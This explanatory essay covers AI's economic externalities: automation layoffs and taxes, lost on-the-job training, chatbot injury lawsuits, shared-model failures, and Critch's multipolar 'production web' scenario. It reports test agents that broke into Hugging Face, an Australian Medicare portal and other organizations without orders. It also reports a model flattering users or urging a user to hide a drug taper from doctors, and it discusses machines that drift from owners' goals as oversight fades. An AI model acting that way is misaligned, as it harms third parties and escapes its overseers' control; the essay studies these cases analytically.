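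A firm can bargain with its own workers or with its rivals. Agreeing on severance pay with its workers makes layoffs more expensive and preserves some of the workers' spending, but the rivals that lose sales are not part of that agreement. An agreement among the firms would include them. However, if all five agreed to stop at 10% automation, each could gain about 2.9 per original worker by quietly returning to 34%, and its rivals could not easily see how it divided its work between people and machines.

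The developers in Fudenberg and Koh's second model can keep such a promise because, if one cheats, a rival can respond by speeding up. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that threat is weaker among employers, because there are more of them and they cannot easily undo automation. The difficulty of undoing automation may be overstated, since employers do reverse some layoffs.

### A tax on automation

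The remaining remedy is a tax on each task a firm automates, equal to the sales that automating it costs other firms. With five firms and lost sales of 30, the tax is 24. The firm then bears the full 30 and stops automating at 10%, the level the firms would have chosen together. In the first example, a tax of just over 4 would have prevented every layoff, but a tax that low fails when the saving is larger. Under a tax of 5, a firm would still make a replacement that saves 20, although it would leave the five firms 10 worse off in total.

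Firms in the second example would be better off with the tax even if the government kept the money, losing 1.9 per original worker instead of 2.4. The government could also give the money to the workers who lost their jobs. A payment of 24 would replace 40% of a wage of 60. Those workers would then spend more, so the lost sales would fall from 30 to 18 and the right tax to 14.4. But a lower tax funds a smaller payment, and the two balance at a tax of about 17, with firms automating about 19% of tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest the tax might be temporary, because retraining could reduce it further.

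The tax would be hard to apply. An inspector can count dismissed employees, but that count would miss firms that automate a task instead of hiring a junior, and new companies that never had people doing the work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that mandatory reporting, payroll records and audits of what firms buy would give a good enough estimate. They also warn that a country acting alone might push automation abroad, and suggest border charges like those that some governments plan or use for carbon. If AI raises output as well as cutting costs, the tax has to be higher than 24 to offset the extra incentive to automate in order to take customers from rivals.

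### Whether displaced workers find new income

The size of the trap depends mostly on how much income displaced workers recover. In the first example, the firms' joint loss disappears once workers recover two-thirds of their old pay. A 1993 study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite as evidence of lasting harm, found that experienced displaced workers lost about a quarter of their earlier earnings in the long run. At that rate, the lost sales fall from 30 to 7.5, and the firms as a group gain 2.5 from replacing a worker. In the second example, the gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to 6. The trap therefore harms owners as well as workers only if displaced workers fare worse than that study found. This could happen if AI displaces so many people at once that they compete for the same few jobs.

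*Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, according to the research firm Forrester. Forrester expects employers to reverse half of those layoffs, offshore or at lower wages. These figures come from a survey of regret and a forecast, and neither measures actual rehiring. If the forecast proves right, its effect on the trap depends on where the new jobs are. A worker who returns at 80% of the old wage spends most of what they spent before, but a job that moves to another country supports spending there and does not restore the original worker's income.

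The model also largely leaves out who receives the money that no longer goes to wages. Replacing a worker who earned 60 gives 10 to the owner and 50 to the supplier of the AI, which pays its own staff, builders and shareholders. If all of them spent half of their income on the industry's product, as the worker did, sales would not fall. In an extension of the model, owners spend some of their profits in the industry, but this cannot close the gap when lost sales exceed the saving. The extension does not count spending by the AI's suppliers, and this omission matters most when AI costs nearly as much as the worker it replaces.

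The economic commentator MacDonell, quoted by Finviz, makes a broader version of this point against a similar Citrini Research scenario in which AI layoffs cause a slump. He argues that production creates income for somebody, who will probably spend or invest it, and that the Federal Reserve still has room to cut interest rates if demand weakens. This argument is strong while rates are well above zero. But if richer owners saved most of their gains and rates reached zero, the Federal Reserve would have much less power to make up for the missing demand.

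*When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, in the newsletter aiwithmike, objects that the model has one closed industry, identical firms and owners who spend nothing, and that the result could reverse if workers quickly found better-paid jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas deal with the last two points in their extensions. They argue that modeling only one industry understates the harm, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. That is true of the total harm, but a software company's former staff spend very little on software, so the loss would fall mainly on shops and landlords. Software companies would therefore have little reason to limit layoffs, even if they all decided together.

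Some argue that people will keep plenty of work whatever AI can do. Gies College of Business (2026) points to comparative advantage, the principle that both parties gain from specializing even when one is better at everything. Computing power is expensive and limited, so firms will use AI where it is worth most and leave other tasks to people. This is a good reason to expect jobs to remain, but it does not determine what they will pay. If computing power becomes cheap, a person's wage for a task that AI can also do cannot stay far above the cost of the AI.

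### Jobs that teach people

A second externality arises even if everyone who loses a job finds another. Junior lawyers learn by reviewing contracts, and junior analysts by cleaning data, so a firm that automates this work also removes the training. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, models an economy in which people acquire skill only through the tasks they perform and later become managers. Their skill is useful throughout the industry, so a firm that trains them does not get most of the benefit.

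Ordinarily a junior could pay for training by accepting a lower wage. Suppose, for simplicity, that a firm has 100 juniors and can save 1,000 by automating their routine work, while each junior would lose learning worth 25 over a career. The juniors would lose 2,500 in total, so they would all be better off if each gave up 10 in wages to match what the firm would save, and the firm kept the work for them. But one junior who offers 25 cannot change a decision worth 1,000, and has no reason to make the offer if the others will not. Afrouzi and colleagues argue that this coordination problem, spread over many workers and firms, keeps private bargains from preventing the loss of training.

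When people learn enough on the job, their model has two stable outcomes. In the first, firms leave many tasks to juniors, who earn less but learn fast, and the low junior wages keep firms from automating more. In the second, junior wages are higher and firms automate so much that nobody learns on the job. Workers are better off over their lifetimes in the first outcome, and the economy produces more. Profits are about the same in both, so employers have no strong reason to move from the worse outcome to the better one, even if they could act together. In the layoff trap, by contrast, owners share an interest in escaping.

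Cheaper AI can increase or reduce the supply of skilled managers. Managers can use it to create new kinds of work, which gives juniors more to learn from, and those juniors become the skilled managers who create further work. But where firms already automate heavily, cheaper AI removes the remaining entry-level tasks, and the supply of skilled managers runs out. Afrouzi and colleagues call this second outcome a human-capital trap.

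A tax on all AI use could backfire because it would also discourage uses that create work. One proposal is to tax the profits from automating tasks and subsidize, at the same rate, the spending that creates and maintains new tasks. Unlike the general profit tax that fails in the layoff model, this tax applies only to gains from automation, so it changes which use of AI is most profitable.

The paper is theoretical, and whether a real economy has two such outcomes is an open question. Some evidence supports the mechanism. Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which participants randomly assigned to use AI acquired less skill. They also cite a 2024 study which found that firms investing heavily in AI grew mainly by developing new products, which fits the more hopeful half of the model.

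### What the employment figures show

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas begin with company announcements. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025 and cited AI as a primary driver in over half of the cases. Such statements are weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, because "we have become more efficient" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people". Planet Earth and Beyond's *Our AI Fears Have Been Confirmed* quotes a finding by the consultancy Oxford Economics that firms "don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale". The numbers are also small for an economy in which employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month.

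Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, sees little evidence in the data, or even in fairly bullish forecasts of AI's effects, that job displacement calls for specially designed policies. HCAMag reports that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think job losses so far are too small for the effect to be detectable. According to their paper, the sign to look for is falling profits in industries that are laying off many people, since technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits.

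The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, uses records from a large payroll company to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Since late 2022, employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, but had held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations. The fall was concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", puts employment of that age group in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

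These results fit the learning model better than the layoff trap. Total employment has not collapsed, so there is little sign that layoffs have reduced demand, but the jobs where people learn have become scarcer. The 19% is a gap between groups, which would also widen if employment grew elsewhere, so it does not mean AI removed one job in five.

Other causes could produce the gap. Jobs that AI can do are mostly done at a screen, so people can often do them from home, and beginners are harder to train remotely. Employers who cut junior hiring after the shift to remote work would produce the same pattern of fewer young workers and stable numbers of older ones. Checking whether junior hiring recovered at firms that brought staff back to the office but kept using AI could help separate the two explanations. Interest rates are another possible cause, since technology firms hired heavily in 2021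 and cut back when rates rose in 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared.

The sociologist Antonio Casilli disputes the 2025 paper more directly in *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, arguing that economists are looking for young workers in the wrong places. Payroll records cover employees, so people who moved into freelance or platform work would seem to have disappeared.

Adoption has also been gradual. In a regular Census Bureau survey, the share of American firms that report using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, so most firms are not yet in a position to replace anyone with it. The survey figure doesn't measure how intensively the firms that do use AI rely on it, and large employers may matter much more than their share of firms suggests.

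### A company that told its engineers to double their output

Competition can change work without removing jobs. Some employers now require staff to use AI. Shopify's chief executive told teams to show that AI could not do a job before asking to hire someone for it, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that set a numerical target.

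In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues check before they become part of a program. The company paid for AI tools without limits. He and colleagues tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

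AI's contribution to this is less certain. Output barely changed when the company announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, and kept rising as the developer used it more. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of co-workers in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised output by about 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave 14% and 18%, the latter not statistically significant. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so some of the difference may come from their motivation.

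People may game a target, for instance by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of that. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure whether the additional code was worth having.

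Adopting AI raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers and around 40% for senior ones, but the differences between engineering grades were not statistically significant. Managers gained most, at 86%, probably because the tools let people who had written little code write more of it. Output rose 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% is statistically uncertain. The study did not measure whether anyone earned more or liked the work better. The company's spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. That is little compared with an engineer's salary, if the extra code is useful.

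Much of the burden fell on code reviewers. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Since the total had tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share that received a review with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

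This resembles the layoff trap on a smaller scale. An engineer who submitted another change got full credit for it under the company's target, while colleagues did most of the checking, and the target did not count their time. Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to approval. The study does not show that engineers would have preferred a slower pace, so it is unclear whether this was a coordination failure among them or a burden they accepted.

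Code quality did not visibly suffer. Engineers reversed no larger a share of merged changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures would miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair later. He and colleagues also regard the company as close to a best case, because it has an unlimited budget and many new projects.

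Engineers learn from one another partly through code review, so the change also affects training. After the target was set, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without comments. Junior engineers at the company now produce far more code, but colleagues give advice on a smaller share of it.

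## What the public bears and gains when developers compete

If unreviewed code causes trouble at the company whose engineers doubled their output, the company itself will bear most of the harm. A frontier developer's mistake can harm people who neither work for it nor buy from it. The developer may sell a product with a fault that testing would have caught, or lose control of a system it is still building. Many other services may also run on its model, so one fault could spread to all of them. A developer without rivals could make the same mistakes, so harm alone does not show that competition caused it.

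### Harm from chatbots

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the release of GPT-4o to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that OpenAI tested the model for a week instead of months. OpenAI denies the claims and answered that, to the extent that anyone can name a cause, Raine's own misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*).

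Later complaints from Tech Justice Law make the same allegation about the release. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) claims that Altman feared falling behind and overruled his safety team, and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) has nearly the same wording. Both repeat the story of the prematurely planned launch party, which the Washington Post reported in 2024, so they add less evidence of a rush than their number suggests. Internal documents could add more if the cases reach trial.

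There are now many such cases. In February 2026 a California court assigned twelve of them to one judge to handle their common questions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were not. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), these states also accuse the company of moving from one release to the next without enough testing.

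Courts have decided much less than the plaintiffs allege, and none of the rulings below decided whether a chatbot caused a death. After a man in Connecticut killed his mother and himself, the estates of both sued OpenAI, one in federal and one in state court. A federal judge refused to halt the federal case until the state case ended, and accused OpenAI of misstating the law, according to Courthouse News. In an earlier case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protects a chatbot's output (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). Character.AI later agreed to settle, according to the website AI Productivity, and a settlement sets no precedent.

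OpenAI is now making the free-speech argument itself, in asking a judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits. In February 2026 a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the user's account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. Relatives, survivors, the school district and the provincial government sued. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that two employees thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI replies that the case did not meet its threshold for contacting them, that it had no duty to warn anyone, and that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. On 17 December the judge will hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to Canada.

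Whoever is right, the dispute is about when a developer should call the police, and one without rivals would have faced the same decision. Whether or not the people who died were OpenAI customers, they could not have protected themselves by choosing a different chatbot.

OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company makes the same claim about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. American courts can hold the maker of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness. If ChatGPT is a service, injured people will usually have to prove that OpenAI was careless, so the company can expect to pay for less of the harm. Even a liability rule set at the right level, as in Choi and colleagues' model, has no effect if a court decides that it does not apply.

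### What a hurried release can explain

One of the newest suits against OpenAI concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy who died around 12 February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her medication and at times encouraged her to keep this from her doctors. No court had ruled on the claim when City News Service published *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model was no longer available. It had removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February.

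That was 21 months after the launch. A shortened test might explain why OpenAI missed a fault in May 2024, but not why the model was still on sale in 2026, after the first lawsuits. OpenAI did remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days because many complained. Several of the families blame the agreeable manner of the model these customers wanted back. Competition may have contributed, since unhappy users could leave for another chatbot, but a company with no rivals would also lose money if its subscribers cancelled.

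OpenAI has admitted one mistake of this kind. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people excessively. Some expert testers had thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users who tried it liked it. The company withdrew it within days and called the release the wrong decision. It described the mistake as trusting users' approval over testers' doubts and didn't mention a rival's schedule.

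### Accidents during development

Unreleased models can also harm people. In 2026, two developers disclosed that systems they were testing or training had broken into other organizations' computers without anyone ordering it. The delays below are measured from the accident to the developer's own notice.

| | When it happened | When the developer gave notice | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Hugging Face (OpenAI)** | 11–13 July | 21 July, publicly | 8 days |
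| **Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI)** | 19 June | 10 September, by email | 83 days |
| **Three organizations (Anthropic)** | From April | 30 July, publicly | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to store and share AI models and data, announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test had taken part.

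On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). Such penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

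An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents the government released in November. OpenAI apparently did not know about the intrusion for 54 days. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, but 29 more days passed before the company emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at the responsible agency saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

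*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. By then it had responded faster to another intrusion, telling the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Australian government has set up a taskforce and is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents. OpenAI says it would welcome the law.

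Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organizations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. One of the models planted software that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in late August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Public accounts describe no compensation for the three organizations.

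Some victims may never learn of an intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare intrusion might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack had led the company to review its earlier training and tests, and it has since informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents. Undiscovered intrusions weaken liability as a deterrent. If victims discover one intrusion in four, a developer that pays for the full harm in each discovered case pays for only a quarter of the harm it does. To make it bear the whole cost, the law would have to charge it four times the harm in each discovered case or make it report every case.

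### Whether competition caused the accidents

Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him saying the attack was one of 80 known incidents. He alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI replies that he is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

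That reply fits two explanations. Controlling capable agents may be hard for anyone, in which case a lone developer would have had accidents too. Or all the labs may be spending too little on control because they are racing. Anthropic's accidents don't show which explanation is right, though they make it harder to blame one company's culture. Testing the two would require a developer with equally capable models and no rivals, and there isn't one.

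OpenAI's spending afterwards offers a little more evidence. Kwon told the inquiry that the share of computing power OpenAI uses to improve alignment had "substantially increased", to a low double-digit percentage, and the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing past incidents. So it could have spent more before July. Competition is one possible reason that it didn't, since computing power used for monitoring cannot also be used to train the next model. Another is that OpenAI underestimated the danger, which could have happened without competition.

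The evidence that competition played a role is even weaker in the Medicare case. The agent had an ordinary research task, and nobody has linked that task or the late email to a competitor's plans. A company competing for customers has a reason to delay bad news, but Kwon's account, that staff treated the matter as a technical one, is just as plausible.

### Many services on the same few models

When one product fails, people can usually switch to another, but that protection is weaker if both run on the same model. On 10 June 2025, a fault at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT for much of the day, along with services that other companies built on its models. The Hugging Face attack carried a similar risk because many developers download models from that site.

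A shared model can do harm even when it works as intended. Suppose three employers each use their own method to screen job applicants, and each method wrongly rejects 10% of suitable people. If the errors are independent, only 10 in 10,000 suitable applicants are rejected by all three. If the employers all switch to one AI model that wrongly rejects only 5%, each makes half as many mistakes, but the mistakes fall on the same people, so all three reject 500 in 10,000. Each employer has a good reason to switch, and the applicants, who are not the model's customers, have no say.

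The employers can lose as well. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, prove that firms that all adopt the same algorithm can hire worse people on average than if each had used its own judgment, even though the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's judgment. If the first firm hires the top-ranked applicant, the next firm has to take the runner-up from the same list, with the same errors, whereas a separate evaluation might have found someone the list undervalued. In some cases, adopting the algorithm is still each firm's best choice whatever the others do, which makes this another prisoner's dilemma.

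Competition between developers helps keep everyone from depending on a single supplier. Employers that can choose among several suppliers add some variety, though it may be less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. Buying from a rival developer therefore does not guarantee an independent opinion.

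### Prices, access and free services

Competition also gives the public some things sooner or at lower prices than it would otherwise get them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. The fastest falls were recent, and Epoch warned that they might not last. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), of the MIT FutureTech group, used a larger set of prices in *The Price of Progress* and found a slower fall, by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

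Much of this fall in price would probably have happened without competition. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the price by a factor of about 3 each year. They used open models to leave out the effect of competition on what sellers charge. If the estimates are comparable, cheaper chips and competition together account for the remaining factor of roughly 2 to 3.

Without competition, however, a seller would keep more of the savings. Suppose the most each person will pay for a service is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the service costs 40 per person to provide. A sole seller makes the most profit at a price of 70, and 30% of people buy. If the cost falls to 10, the most profitable price falls only to 55, and 45% buy. Rivals who undercut one another until they sell near cost would bring the price down to about 10, and about 90% would buy.

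These price falls are for a fixed level of performance, and people and companies that want the newest models may be paying more each year. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2026), Toby Ord asked what it costs to have an agent do the longest tasks it can manage. He found moderate evidence that the cost per hour of work was rising, and for some models was already close to that of a human engineer. The price war therefore most benefits people who are content with last year's abilities.

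Many people use generative AI for free. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that it gave American adults benefits worth about $97 billion a year, far more than they spent on it. They asked users how much money they would want to give it up for a month, and the average answer was $98. Such answers are rough. They also value chatbots as a whole, so users would lose much less than a quarter of the $97 billion if one new model were delayed by three months, because they would still have the old one. The four subscribers who sued over an alleged slowdown are claiming that smaller loss.

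The same reach means that even rare faults can harm many people. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Some of them cannot afford or reach a doctor. But if the advice seriously harmed one in a million of them, that would be more than 300 people a week.

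### Who gains and who is exposed

California gains more from the industry than almost anywhere else. Venture capital for AI companies, about half of it tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Australians paid for the staff who had to check and repair the Medicare portal, and they get none of California's tax revenue. Many Australians do gain the use of chatbots, but they would have had them even if OpenAI had monitored its agents better. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

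OpenAI argues that releasing AI widely makes everyone safer, because more people can then help society adapt to it. Altman and Pachocki compare this to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving. The comparison is fair for ChatGPT's users. Like drivers, they get the benefit and can learn to take care. Hugging Face and the families in Tumbler Ridge are more like pedestrians. Seat belts did not protect pedestrians, but most governments eventually required drivers to carry insurance that pays the strangers they injure. American law does not require AI developers to carry equivalent insurance.

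## How harm can arise without any one actor causing it

After the Hugging Face attack, investigators could name a company, its agents and a date. Harm is harder to trace when it builds up from many firms' ordinary decisions and stopping any one firm would change little. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines several such cases, in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is the cause.

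### Processes that outlast their participants

Critch calls a process robust if it continues when somebody diverts one of the participants, and agent-agnostic if it matters little which participant does what. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and that friend catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the way, and different people lead at different times. Critch adds that keeping one friend away from the restaurant can be harder than persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere.

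Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, explains such outcomes through the roles in a market. He would first check whether the market has monopolies, unions or regulators that serve the industry, and then look at what particular firms did.

A process of this kind needs something to keep it on course, as a thermostat keeps a room warm. In an economy, competition can do this, because firms that produce more slowly lose customers to faster ones. The process has no procedure for making decisions, and Critch warns against treating it as an agent. He counts the race to the bottom on AI safety as one such process. Some of these processes are useful, and he supports a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market in which regulators compete to manage AI risks.

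A harmful outcome that doesn't depend on any one actor can still depend on how many actors take part. In the earlier layoff example, if one of the five firms closed, the other four would still replace their workers, but if two closed, the remaining three would keep their workers. For any real market, it therefore helps to ask how many participants would have to drop out before the result changed.

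### The production web

Critch's main story, the "production web", begins when competing technology companies sell software that analyzes a firm's cash flow, work and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their jobs, including settling conflicts. To replace managers, the software has to do the whole job better or more cheaply, and owners have to let it make decisions instead of only giving advice.

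Firms that keep human managers then fall behind, which pushes the others to automate. This step depends on slow firms quickly losing out to faster competitors. One reader of the post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object to automation. The slow growth in the share of American firms using AI supports the objection, although the firms in the story have much better software than those firms do.

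Next, the most automated companies trade mainly with each other, because they negotiate and deliver faster. They include suppliers of materials, property, construction and electricity, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, so together they can operate without buying from anyone else. One of them develops software that improves the management software, and within a few years the companies replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. This is a much bigger step than automating office work, since the machines have to mine, build and repair everything they depend on.

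In Critch's scenario, each company roughly maximizes production, but it actually pursues the objectives its software learned when developers tuned it for productive business practices. For this to cause harm, those objectives must differ from what the owners want, and the owners must fail to notice or correct the difference. The board members are worried, but they cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content.

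Governments fall behind too. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show harm under the consumer welfare standard, which American courts use in competition cases. But governments have other laws, and a company that drains a river breaks water law even if its products are cheap. The story therefore depends on governments failing at nearly everything, including taxation and inspection.

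By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, they rely on the companies for basic needs, and the companies can defend their facilities. Production gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without. This last step can happen only if the companies no longer need people as customers, workers or owners, and nobody can force them to leave enough for people to live on.

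Critch argues that the details of this story can change without changing the ending, so it is less improbable than its many conditions may make it seem. In a second version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries loosen their rules too or lose influence.

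In an example with invented numbers, a story with six steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before, has a 12% chance overall. If each step can happen in two independent ways, each with a 70% chance, then each step has a 91% chance and the story has a 57% chance. That 57% is too high if the same obstacle can block both ways. For example, a government able to shut down automated companies could do so whether they had automated managers or engineers first.

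Critch applies the same reasoning to war. Two countries each build a system that detects attacks and retaliates with full force. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. The result is the same if officials must approve the retaliation but are instructed to trust the system. Better detectors would help, and so would a relationship in which neither country relied on threats of total destruction.

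### Whether loyal machines would prevent it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued in the comments under Critch's post that every machine in the story is misaligned with its owner, so the story describes the familiar problem of making one system serve one person. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had made the same objection.

Christiano accepts that competition would make companies automate, trade and invest heavily. But a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would do all of this too, and would then use the proceeds as the shareholders wished. So competition explains the high output but not why the owners stop benefiting. Christiano asks why a loyal automated chief executive would not tell the board where things were heading and ask for its help in avoiding disaster. If food or oxygen ran short, loyal machines would work to secure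 them, just as Critch's machines secure electricity.

He also thinks that caring for people costs too little to make someone lose a competition. He estimates that if the average investor saves 99% of income and a person saves 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth halves by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger. The loss is closer to a third if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved. The table uses that assumption, with the same economic growth and average savings rate.

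| Fraction of income that people save | Growth of their wealth | Their share of the economy, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **95%** | 6,900 times | 69% |
| **50%** | 105 times | 1% |
| **25%** | 10 times | 0.1% |

Christiano puts the world's present saving rate at roughly 25%. At that rate, people would become ten times richer but lose nearly all their share of the economy. They would avoid poverty, but if the danger is that others will control the land and water, their share matters more than their wealth, because ownership and political influence tend to go together. Christiano can answer that very rich people could live well on 5% of their income and save the rest.

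Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his version, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly at first, and the board corrects it. The board then finds that the meetings slow the company down and tells the machine to hold fewer. The machine warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they reach no agreement, and competition law may hinder one.

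Small errors can also add up. If a system preserves 99.99% of what its owner wants at each step and the losses compound, about 37% is left after 10,000 steps and almost nothing after a million. If a board fully corrected the system every 100 steps, the figure would stay above 99%. In this example, the danger comes much more from ending those corrections than from the original flaw. Nobody knows whether errors in real systems compound this way.

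Christiano disagreed, saying that a machine that keeps its board content with each decision while moving away from what the board wants is a standard example of misalignment. He and Critch differ here mainly about whether to use that word, since both think better alignment would reduce the downsides of the board's choice. They disagree more about what to do. Critch would have more researchers study how companies and countries can bargain with each other. Christiano thinks coordination among reasonably loyal AI systems would be much like coordination among people, so he would rather improve alignment and the institutions people already use.

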